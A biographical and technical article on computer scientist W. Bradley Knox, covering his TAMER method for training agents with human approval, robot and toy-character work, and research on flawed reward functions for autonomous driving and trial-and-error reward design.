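# W. Bradley Knox: from training agents with human reward to research on reward design

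## Doctoral work at UT Austin: teaching agents by approval and disapproval, 2005 to 2012

W. Bradley (Brad) Knox is a computer scientist who studies how people can tell a learning machine what they want. He works at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) as a research associate professor. In 2008, as a doctoral student, he published a method for training a computer program using only a person's approval and disapproval, years before companies trained chatbots on human judgements. Much of his later research examines the assumptions behind that kind of training.

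Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which an agent, meaning a program that acts, tries actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes a situation s and takes an action a. A reward function gives a number to each step and so defines what the agent learns to pursue. For chess, a designer might write +1 for a winning move, −1 for a losing one and 0 for everything else. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and the sequence of situations and actions that follows is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly counted for less:

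return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1. At 1, a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value, and at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the designer's reward function with one the system learns from people's judgements. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers usually apply it to language models. They start with a model that can already follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences between its answers, train a reward model on those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

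Knox earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Texas A&M, then a master's and a doctorate in computer science at UT Austin, according to UT Austin's *Three Researchers to Focus on Cross-Cutting Themes in Ethical AI* (2024). His doctoral supervisor was Peter Stone, who still collaborates with him. Knox's vita at UT Austin begins with RoboCup, the robot football competition, where his team won the 2005 coach league, a contest in modelling opponents. It also lists papers with the psychologists Bradley Love and Todd Maddox, including one on how humans teach agents.

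### TAMER: learning what a trainer will approve of

An RL agent may need hundreds or thousands of attempts to learn a task, and on a physical robot every poor attempt takes time and wears the hardware. A person who understands the task could help the agent learn faster, but programming the agent takes technical training, and demonstrating the task takes skill at it. Judging an attempt is easier. In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) therefore asked trainers only to watch an agent and signal whether it was doing well or badly.

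The trainer watches the agent on a screen and gives it human reward by pressing one key for good and another for bad. These signals arrive late, because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a fast-moving agent may have taken several more actions by then. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore divided each signal among recent actions. They assumed a probability distribution for the trainer's reaction time and gave each action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. In one task they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, so a 0.15-second action that fell wholly inside that window received 37.5 per cent of the credit.

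The program then learns a function H(s, a), which predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action a in situation s. This is supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples, and the trainer's signals are the labels. After each key press, the program compares the signal with its prediction and adjusts the function to reduce the error. It makes no adjustment when the trainer presses nothing, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or absent. At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

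TAMER has a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already considered an action's later consequences. A person who disapproves of a chess move usually does so because of where it leads, whereas a chess program with a coded reward gets no useful feedback until the game ends and must then work out which moves deserved the credit. TAMER can still try new actions even though it always takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If a trainer keeps punishing a bad action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of some alternative, and the agent switches.

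Before TAMER, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people use reward to train an agent in a simulated kitchen, and Charles Isbell and colleagues built a chat-room program that learned from its users' reactions. Both systems fed the human signal into a standard RL algorithm as if it were coded reward. TAMER introduced an explicit model of what the trainer would approve of, which the agent could keep using after the trainer left.

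Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, four of them with no background in computer science. Each action was the final placement of a falling piece, so the actions came slowly enough for trainers to judge each one separately. After the trainers had done two practice runs, Knox and Stone recorded a mean of 65.89 lines cleared by the third game. One earlier learning program had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, and three others had learned nothing in their first hundred games. But those three eventually peaked at 3,183, 348,895 and 586,103 lines, after 1,500 to 5,000 games. Most of the TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought the agent would get no better. TAMER's early lead also depends somewhat on which program it is compared with, since an abandoned variant of the 50-line program had cleared about 42 lines in its third game before losing what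 it had learned. The demonstration was memorable enough that people kept calling Knox "The Tetris Guy", according to Robohub's *Brad Knox*.

The other test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car at the bottom of a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty episodes (attempts from start to finish), with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), an established RL algorithm, one tuned for the highest total reward over three episodes and the other over twenty. On average, the TAMER agents beat the three-episode version throughout and the twenty-episode version for the first five episodes, after which they were about level with it. Agents trained by the best five trainers beat both versions, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse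 than the twenty-episode version. The comparison probably understates how many episodes the trainers saved, because the episode counts leave out the fifty or more rounds of trial runs Knox and Stone used to tune each version of Sarsa(λ).

### Adding a coded reward

Agents trained with human reward learned quickly but reached a lower final level of performance, while agents trained with coded reward tended to learn more slowly but end up performing better. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both advantages with a family of methods called TAMER+RL. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an RL task.) They took two finished models H from the mountain car trainers, one typical and one the best of the nineteen, and tested eight ways of using each model to guide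 Sarsa(λ) over 500 episodes. Sarsa(λ) learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in situation s.

| Method | How H enters the learning | Result against Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add H to the coded reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| 2 | Give H to the learner as an extra input | Worse |
| 3 | Start Q off as a copy of H | Slight, inconsistent gain |
| 4 | Add a fixed multiple of H to Q everywhere | Better |
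| 5 | Offer TAMER's favourite action as an extra action | Better with the best H, much worse with the typical one |
| 6 | Add H to Q only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best overall |
| 7 | Let TAMER choose the action, with a fading probability | Second best |
| 8 | Turn H into a bonus for reaching promising situations | Little effect |

Methods 1, 6 and 7 nudge the agent towards actions the trainer would approve of, then phase out that influence; in method 6, the weight on H shrank by 2 per cent after each episode. Methods 2, 3 and 5 interfere with the learner's own model at the outset, and they were among the four weakest. Nearly all the methods did better when Q started low. When Q starts too high, each action the agent tries looks worse afterwards, so steering the agent towards good actions makes those actions look worse than the ones it never tried.

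Most of the successful combinations finished at a level of performance that Sarsa(λ) alone did not reach even with 1,000 episodes. However, Knox and Stone tested only one task and one RL algorithm, and they reported each method's results at its best setting. The paper won the best student paper award at the 2010 conference on autonomous agents.

In the 2010 version, the person had to finish training before RL began. Knox and Stone's *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011) let the trainer step in at any time. This required a way to decide how strongly H should influence the agent at each moment and in each kind of situation, since a trainer may have commented often on one part of the task and never on another. They presented the simultaneous version in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), at the same conference series as the 2010 paper.

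### Why the discount factor matters

With a discount factor of 0, the agent can learn what to do in each situation but not the goal of the task. If something blocks its usual route to a goal, an agent that valued the goal could plan another route, but a TAMER agent needs new training. It would therefore be useful to treat human reward like any other reward and let the agent consider future reward.

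A small example shows the trouble with doing so. A goal lies five steps from the start, and a trainer gives +1 for each step towards it. The agent can also take the first step, for +1, and then step back to the start, for which the trainer gives nothing. With a discount factor of 1, walking to the goal earns 5 and ends the episode, while this two-step loop earns 1 per lap without limit, so the agent circles forever. A moderate discount may not help. At 0.9, the walk is worth about 4.1 and endless looping about 5.3. At 0.7, the walk is worth more, about 2.8 compared with 2.0. At 0, the agent compares only the next rewards, +1 for going on and nothing for turning back, so it reaches the goal.

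In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) called this the positive circuits problem and showed that real trainers create it. Of 46 people who had trained Tetris or mountain car agents, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave net positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

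They then took the 19 reward models from the mountain car trainers and had an RL algorithm maximise each one at different discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score because the car never reached the goal. At 0.99, 18 of them did. The failing agents collected more predicted human reward than the successful ones. The comparison may be unfair to high discount factors, because the trainers had originally taught agents that considered only immediate reward and may have adapted to them.

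A further experiment addressed the objection by fixing the discount factor before training began. Knox and Stone recruited 42 people online to train a simulated robot in a small maze, at a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the groups were too small to show whether 0 and 0.7 differed. Some trainers tried to adapt, including one in the 0.9 group who reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 finished reward models contained at least one loop with a net positive reward.

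These tasks all end when the agent reaches a goal, which is part of the problem because the ending cuts off reward. Knox and Stone suggested hiding the ending from the agent, so that reaching the goal would look like an ordinary step back to the start. In the example above, walking to the goal would then earn five points every five steps, while the loop would earn only one every two. Human reward can therefore support looking ahead, but only if the designer first changes how the agent sees the task. Knox's project page at UT Austin reports that his dissertation contains the first success in learning from human reward with a high discount factor. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) developed the approach through six experiments.

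Knox defended his dissertation on 17 August 2012, according to his *The Defense Talk*. *Learning from Human-Generated Reward* (2012) examines how far agents can use "the information contained in human-generated signals of reward" to learn tasks that require a series of decisions. Its abstract lists TAMER, TAMER+RL, the work on discounting and two psychological studies of the trainers. In one study, Knox changed the role that trainers believed they had, and in the other the agent misbehaved on purpose at chosen moments. In 2013 the dissertation won the Bert Kay award for best dissertation in UT Austin's computer science department and was runner-up for the international Victor Lesser award, according to UT Austin's *Brad Knox*. By then Knox had become a postdoc at the MIT Media Lab.

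### Does feedback depend on the learner?

TAMER's function H(s, a) depends only on the situation and the action, so it assigns an action the same praise whether the learner is a beginner or an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback that way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to cross a grid without stepping on certain cells. The researchers had actually scripted the dog, and in the third and last round every participant saw the same mediocre route. Their feedback on it depended on how the dog had performed in the first two rounds. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of the last round drew an average of +9.8 from people who had previously watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched a mediocre one and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one.

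COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues developed, treats each signal as a measure of how much better or worse an action is than what the learner's current policy would achieve. This quantity shrinks towards zero as the learner masters an action, which fits the common observation that trainers praise less as training goes on. When they trained a small wheeled robot, COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, while TAMER learned three and tended to forget. In one case, they used a burst of rewards to teach the TAMER robot to stay put near a ball, but when they later rewarded it just once for staying, it moved off. The single reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the model lowered its estimate for staying.

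Knox and Stone had partly anticipated this in 2008, when they described human reward as a moving target because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. For that reason they chose learning methods that favour recent signals. These methods can follow a slow drift in standards, but they do not help in the case of the robot by the ball.

The evidence for COACH varies in strength. The robot's trainer was one of the paper's authors and used techniques that suit COACH. In a simulated comparison, TAMER failed badly when the feedback came from a formula matching COACH's assumption, but it did slightly better than COACH when the feedback rated actions without regard to the learner. The dog experiment is stronger evidence, since ordinary participants gave the feedback and its sign changed. It counts against TAMER as a description of how people teach. How much this mismatch hurts TAMER's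 performance in practice depends on the trainer and the task.

### TAMER's place in the history of RLHF

On the Future of Life Institute's *Brad Knox* page, Knox writes that his dissertation "pioneered" the RLHF approach that is now a key step in training language models. The natural way to test that claim is to compare his dissertation with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose preference-based method brought human feedback to deep neural networks.

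Their system shows a person two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from these choices, assuming that the person is more likely to pick the clip with the higher total reward. If the totals differ by 1, the basic formula gives the clip with the higher total a 73 per cent chance of being picked. Meanwhile, an RL algorithm trains the agent to maximise the learned reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time, although there was no obvious way to write a reward function for that behaviour.

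In both TAMER and Christiano and colleagues' method, a person without programming skill judges behaviour instead of demonstrating it, the system fits a predictive model to those judgements, and the agent learns from the model's predictions with no coded reward. A TAMER trainer rates what the agent has just done, while Christiano and colleagues' raters choose between two examples of behaviour. Choosing spares people from having to keep a consistent scale, but it requires a preference model, an assumed rule linking what people want to what they pick, which Knox would later study closely. TAMER treats H as a complete assessment of each action and does not consider future rewards, whereas Christiano and colleagues add up the learned rewards over time and use RL to account for later consequences.

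Christiano and colleagues cite the 2009 TAMER paper, Knox's dissertation and a 2013 paper by Knox and Stone. They acknowledge that TAMER also learns a reward function, but add that it did so in "much simpler settings" where an agent can learn the desired policy fairly quickly. They trace their basic approach to two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and their way of asking for comparisons to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Pairwise RLHF therefore descends directly from other researchers' work. "Pioneered" is fair if it means that Knox and Stone were among the first to have an agent learn a model of a person's evaluations and act on it, and Lambert likewise counts TAMER among the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF. The word is too strong if it means that the method now used on language models grew out of TAMER.

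## MIT, a toy-robot company and Google: making machines behave like characters

After defending his dissertation, Knox joined Cynthia Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab, where he worked on personalization for an educational robots project, according to Robohub. He tried to build machines that people would respond to as characters, both there and later at his own company and at Google. At MIT he first trained a robot with approval and disapproval, then had robots copy a person who had operated them.

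### Training a physical robot

Until 2013, TAMER had worked only in simulation. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal used it to train Nexi, a wheeled robot at MIT. Infrared cameras measured the distance and direction from Nexi to an object that the trainer could move around the floor. Based on those two numbers, Nexi turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still. The trainer gave feedback with a presentation remote that had one button for +1 and another for −1.

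To predict the reward for an action, the program averaged the feedback from the most similar earlier moments when Nexi had taken that action. It used more of these moments as training went on (five after 25 examples, ten after 100), so a single mistaken button press mattered less. It also scaled down feedback from less similar moments, which kept a few early punishments from making Nexi stop taking an action entirely.

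Knox taught five behaviours with the same program, changing only the feedback he gave and how he moved the object.

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up and stop just short of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
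| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Nearly all the failed sessions failed because what the trainer saw did not match the program's record of what was happening. Most often, the object had moved out of the cameras' range, and Nexi kept acting on its last known position while Knox gave feedback based on where it actually was. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved this. Nexi also took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action, so feedback could go to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each action last longer, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the others, to give the trainer time to see it and respond.

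Knox taught "go to" before adding the alarm. He then taught the other four in consecutive sessions, helped by the alarm, an extra half day of practice and a better teaching strategy. The table therefore does not show that "go to" was the hardest.

Knox and colleagues described this as the first time anyone had taught a robot purely through free-form human reward. In an earlier project, the trainer had followed a fixed rule for when to reward and punish. Knox was Nexi's only trainer, and the paper gives no score for how reliably the finished robot behaved. The study showed that an expert could quickly teach several simple behaviours, but not whether the technically unskilled people the method was meant for could do the same. UT Austin lists a best paper award for Knox from that year's International Conference on Social Robotics, where the study appeared.

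### The person as part of the learning system

Knox also designed and taught a course at MIT called Interactive Machine Learning, according to *bots_alive with Bradley Knox* (Nash, 2017). On his Future of Life Institute page, he describes it as the world's first course on the subject.

Traditionally, specialists build a machine-learning model, show the results to the people who will use it, and go away to revise it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), an overview that Knox co-wrote, gives the example of biochemists who met with specialists to review a computer's grouping of proteins. If the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, they had to wait until the next meeting for a new version. In interactive machine learning, the model changes slightly after each piece of input, so people without technical training can see the effect and adjust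 their next input.

The overview's main argument is that researchers must study the users of such systems as well as the algorithms, because users and systems influence each other. For example, a professional cellist who was training a program called Wekinator to recognise her gestures discovered from its output that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

Another case is active learning, in which the program chooses which examples a person labels. This usually reduces the number of labels it needs. When Cakmak and colleagues tried it with a robot, however, people found the constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. Robots that asked questions only some of the time learned just as fast, and people liked them better and particularly liked deciding when the robot could ask.

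Some of the cases suggest that approval and disapproval are too limited a way to teach. In Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated kitchen, people rewarded objects the agent had not yet used, such as an empty bowl, to hint at what it should do next, although they had been told they could not direct its actions. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the agent to use these hints, it learned significantly better. In another study, people could teach a simulated drone through demonstrations, examples of concepts or feedback, and nobody used feedback alone.

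Amershi and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate their argument, so the overview cannot show how often richer forms of teaching help. In one case with mixed results, people could inspect and adjust a text classifier's reasoning. Most made it significantly more accurate, but all had difficulties, such as choosing which of thousands of word features to change.

### Learning from a hidden operator

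Many social robots used in therapy and education are secretly controlled by a person, because it is hard to program a robot to interact freely with people. Researchers call this Wizard-of-Oz control. In *Learning from the Wizard* (2016), Knox, Spaulding and Breazeal used recordings of such sessions to train a robot to take over from its operator.

A child aged four to eight sat opposite a small robot, with a tablet between them. In the tablet's game, the child mixed colours by tapping leaves to drop pigment into a birdbath. The robot had 30 possible actions:

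- 15 emotional sounds or remarks, each with a matching movement
- 5 ways of leaning over and doing something in the game
- 9 prompts, such as asking for a particular colour or telling the child to take a turn
- doing nothing new

First, a hidden operator chose all the robot's actions while the system recorded each session. The researchers divided the recordings into tenths of a second and described each moment with 122 numbers, including the colour of the water and the time since the child last did something. They labelled each moment with whatever the operator had just chosen. From these examples, the program learned to estimate how likely the operator was to choose each action in a given situation. The model therefore predicts what a person would do, unlike TAMER, which predicts what a person would approve of.

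When the robot ran on its own, it made a random choice every tenth of a second, weighted by those probabilities. An operator starts nothing new in most tenths of a second, so a robot that always took the most likely option would probably just sit there. With random choices, a robot that has a 5 per cent chance of celebrating at each step will celebrate after about two seconds on average.

The training data came from 29 participants, although MIT Media Lab's *Learning from the Wizard* page lists 37 in the demonstration phase. The researchers then randomly assigned 85 other children to play with the tablet alone, with a robot controlled by a hidden operator, or with the robot running on its own. On several of 11 behavioural measures, children who played with either robot differed significantly from the tablet-only group. They volunteered to play longer, mixed more complex colours, smiled more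 and looked down at the screen less. None of the measures differed significantly between the two robot groups.

Another experimenter, who did not know which robot each child had played with, asked the children whether a person was controlling it. In the group with the autonomous robot, 52.8 per cent thought so, compared with 47.2 per cent in the group with the human-controlled robot. Answers of "undecided" or "both" counted as half a vote each way. Either the children could not tell the difference or, at that age, many were guessing.

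The results support the claim that the learned robot kept most of the benefits of the human-controlled one. They do not show that the two were equally good, because a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups averaging fewer than 30 children. The experiment also had no robot that followed hand-written rules or acted at random, so some of the advantage over the tablet might have come from having any lively robot at the table.

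### bots_alive

Knox left research from 2015 to 2018 and founded a toy-robot company, according to his biography in *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference* (2025). The company was first called Emoters and made bots_alive. HuffPost's *Bots_Alive Review, A Hack To Bring Hexbug Spiders To Life?* names the other founder as Eric Zavesky, who had studied computer vision at Columbia University.

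Knox wanted to make robots that people would treat as simple pets, closer to a hamster or an iguana than to a dog. In O'Reilly's *Brad Knox on creating a strong illusion of life*, he explained why he started from the MIT puppetry research. A designer normally writes rules for a character, such as running away when someone moves a hand quickly. Knox expected that a model of a person who had controlled the character through many interactions would produce more natural behaviour, because people find it hard to write down why they act as they do.

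To avoid manufacturing a robot, the company sold a kit for the Hexbug Spider, an existing remote-controlled toy. The owner put a sticker on the spider and set out one blue block and four red ones, all with markings the app could recognise. A phone or tablet propped above the play area tracked the spider and blocks with its camera. The app chose the spider's actions and sent commands through an infrared transmitter in the headphone socket, replacing the toy's remote control. HuffPost's reviewer liked the spider's movement but worried about children propping an expensive phone over the edge of a table.

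The spider had simple goals. It headed for the blue block and treated the red ones as obstacles. Its manner of moving came from machine learning. Digital Trends' *Bots_alive uses your smartphone to drive artificially intelligent spider robots* reports that a person improvised with the spider for long periods, in what Knox called "puppet sessions", and that the company trained a model on the recordings to assign probabilities to the spider's actions. The spider hesitated, took indirect routes and sometimes pushed at the obstacles. The reviewer for Make:'s *Do Humans Dream of Robotic Pets?* thought some of its touches looked like curiosity.

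Knox told Digital Trends that the spider did things nobody had trained it to do. For example, when children put the blue block on top of a stack of red ones, the spider would knock the stack over. Make: explains that the camera looked down from above, so the app detected only the blue block and sent the spider straight towards it. The evidence that the spider seemed alive consists of demonstrations, play tests and reviewers' impressions, with no controlled comparison like the one at MIT.

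The Kickstarter campaign began on 24 January 2017, according to Robots-Blog's *bots_alive® launches Kickstarter campaign for AI-powered robotic creatures* (2017). New Atlas' *bots_alive adds AI and augmented reality to basic toy robots* reports that it aimed to raise $15,000 and priced the kit at $35, or $60 with a spider included. The campaign reached its goal in less than two days. In 2016, the US National Science Foundation had also awarded the company a small-business research grant for work on animal-like robot companions, with Knox as principal investigator. *Make:* linked this grant to the possibility that owners could train their robots with rewards and punishments, which would have brought TAMER's teaching method into a toy.

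Dash Robotics (2017), which made connected toys for companies such as Mattel, announced on 16 November that it had bought Bots Alive and planned to add the company's technology to its own toy platform. UT Austin lists Knox as lead technologist on a Dash Robotics project that was a finalist for a Hasbro innovation award in 2018.

Before the Kickstarter launch, Knox talked with O'Reilly about the question of deception raised by making machines seem alive. He thought it should be illegal for a robot or chatbot to pass widely as human without revealing what it was, because companies could use such machines to manipulate people's emotions. He also objected to the Turing test for rewarding deception. He preferred his own products to be like cartoon characters, which viewers respond to while knowing they are not real. By that standard, a robot spider is a safer design than the robot in the MIT experiment,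 where about half the children were wrong about whether a person was controlling it.

### Animated characters at Google

According to his 2025 biography, Knox was a senior research scientist at Google in recent years. The biography does not date the job, but Google's research site lists him as a co-author of a paper from 2022, which gives some indication of when he was there. The paper, *Toward Believable Acting for Autonomous Animated Characters* by Curtis, Adalgeirsson and colleagues, again aimed to create an illusion of life, this time on a screen.

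Their character was a stylized four-legged animal in a virtual habitat. The system's brain used reinforcement learning and, guided by built-in motivational drives, produced signals for what the character was doing, feeling and attending to. A second part turned those signals into movement through procedural animation, which computes motion in real time instead of playing back finished clips. The researchers also drew up design principles from animation, psychology and human-computer interaction to help viewers suspend disbelief.

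A human operator's choices had shaped the robot's behaviour in both the MIT study and the toy. At Google, the designers gave the character its own drives and used reinforcement learning to produce its actions. Participants in a user study rated it favourably on how alive it seemed and on its ability to experience emotions. Curtis and colleagues say these ratings are consistent with participants finding the character believable. That conclusion is suitably cautious, because a character can seem alive and emotional without its actions making sense to the viewer.

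## Reward design: what goes wrong in driving and how to specify rewards better

Knox came back to UT Austin to build a research team for Bosch, the car-parts supplier. In October 2019, he wrote to a mailing list that he had just begun (Knox 2019, *RL and LfD research positions at Bosch / UT Austin*; LfD is learning from demonstration). The team had offices in the computer science building and worked with Peter Stone and Scott Niekum, who ran a robotics lab there. It planned to publish research and to supply algorithms for Bosch's autonomous vehicles. Alessandro Allievi co-led the site, and the team was part of Stone's research group, according to UT Austin Computer Science's *Bridging Gap Between Industry and Academia*. Knox's 2025 biography calls the team the Bosch Learning Agents Lab.

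Bosch hired Knox to work on RL for driving, but his Future of Life Institute page says he became interested in the narrower question of how a car could know what people want from its driving, and how existing research told it. One project on this question, EMPATHIC (2020), explored how an agent could infer a reward function from implicit feedback such as facial expressions. Unlike TAMER's trainers, who had to press a key, people could give this feedback just by reacting.

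Most researchers in the field wrote their reward functions by hand, which is difficult for driving. A chess programmer can reward a win, but a good drive depends on arrival, time, safety, fuel, comfort and the law. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators may weigh these differently.

### Reward functions that rank a crash above staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 published papers on RL for driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. From this work they developed eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

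| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for how to drive, added without a guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | A worse trajectory with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | Willingness to accept more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 failed |
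| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns extra reward | No catastrophic cases, one milder case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes the function ignores, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes the function counts twice, such as repair costs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 groups that described their process |
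| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the discount factor or when an attempt ends | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping means adding hints to the reward so that the agent learns faster. Designers use it because the real reward, for arriving safely, comes only at the end of a drive. In the 19 papers, hints included rewards for overtaking and penalties for straying from the centre of the lane. Such hints can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically. Researchers have developed shaping methods that provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that clearly used shaping discussed such a guarantee or separated the hints from the true reward.

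For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate returns for nine of the ten closely studied papers, and in seven of those the crashing car scored higher. One of the seven was the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward function gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 for swerving fully into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway scored about 501, and a parked car scored 0.

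The two remaining functions put the crash last, but that does not make them cautious enough. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the probability of a crash is q, the expected return from driving is

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

This is positive when q is below 1/6, so an agent maximising this reward would drive rather than stay parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ended in a crash.

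One of the two real functions gives almost exactly this result. It gave a car +1 for reaching the other side of an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Crossing in four seconds scores 0.8, waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1, and crashing halfway scores −10.1. Trying to cross therefore scores better on average than waiting unless more than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is a crash every 0.11 kilometres. For the other function, from the LeTS-Drive system, it is a crash every 1.02 kilometres.

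Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the rates of police-reported collisions among US drivers. They estimated the rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even LeTS-Drive's function, the stricter of the two, would rank driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (Knox's Future of Life Institute page puts the figure at 4,000, but the paper's March 2022 version gives 2,000.)

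A designer might set a low crash penalty to help the agent learn. If the penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that its best option is not to drive, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward function would reflect how much people mind crashes.

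The test evaluates reward functions, so it does not show that any trained car crashed once a kilometre or that such a car was on the road. The researchers had worked mostly in simulators, and one of the seven functions that ranked the crash above parking came from a racing video game. All nine functions also scored a completed trip higher than a crash, so an agent that could drive safely would have a reason to. Problems arise when the agent cannot drive safely, or when it can gain something else by taking a risk. The exact figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, and on leaving out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

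Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes instead of methods, defining any shaping separately, reporting returns with and without it, and publishing the full specification of the task. When they tried to design a driving reward themselves, they had trouble even with rewarding progress towards the destination. If half the route earns half the credit, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though the researchers would much rather use the second.

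They also suggested expressing every outcome in money, so that designers could add outcomes up without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death costs $11.60, which a designer can compare directly with the cost of fuel and time.

### How experts write reward functions

The eight research groups that described their process had all written a reward function, watched an agent learn from it, adjusted the function and tried again. Serena Booth, then at MIT, led a study with Knox and colleagues of the consequences of this trial and error, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They used a task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent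 chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. A reward function for the task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues first trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and changed the learning settings. A function's performance at one discount factor barely predicted its performance at another. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A designer who tunes a reward function until one agent does well may therefore end up with a function that works only for that agent, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward function may suit the algorithm its designer used while tuning.

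They then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Most were graduate students, and all had taken a course in RL, used it or done research on it. To test for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents with each person's reward functions using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's discarded function scored 138,092 over all of training with one algorithm, compared with 1,031 for the one submitted. This definition of overfitting is broad, because the final choice had to do much worse with only one of the three algorithms, and the researchers set aside the participant's own choice of algorithm.

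The other main result, which does not depend on the choice of algorithm, is that 16 of the 30 (53 per cent) submitted a reward function that was wrong for the task. Even an agent that maximised such a function perfectly would do the wrong thing in some layouts. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed only when the two were far apart.

The participants talked aloud as they worked, which helped explain their mistakes. Most (83 per cent) gave each state a number based on how good they judged it to be. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned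 how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues connect this with Knox and Stone's finding that people who train an agent with approval and disapproval also judge each action on its own.

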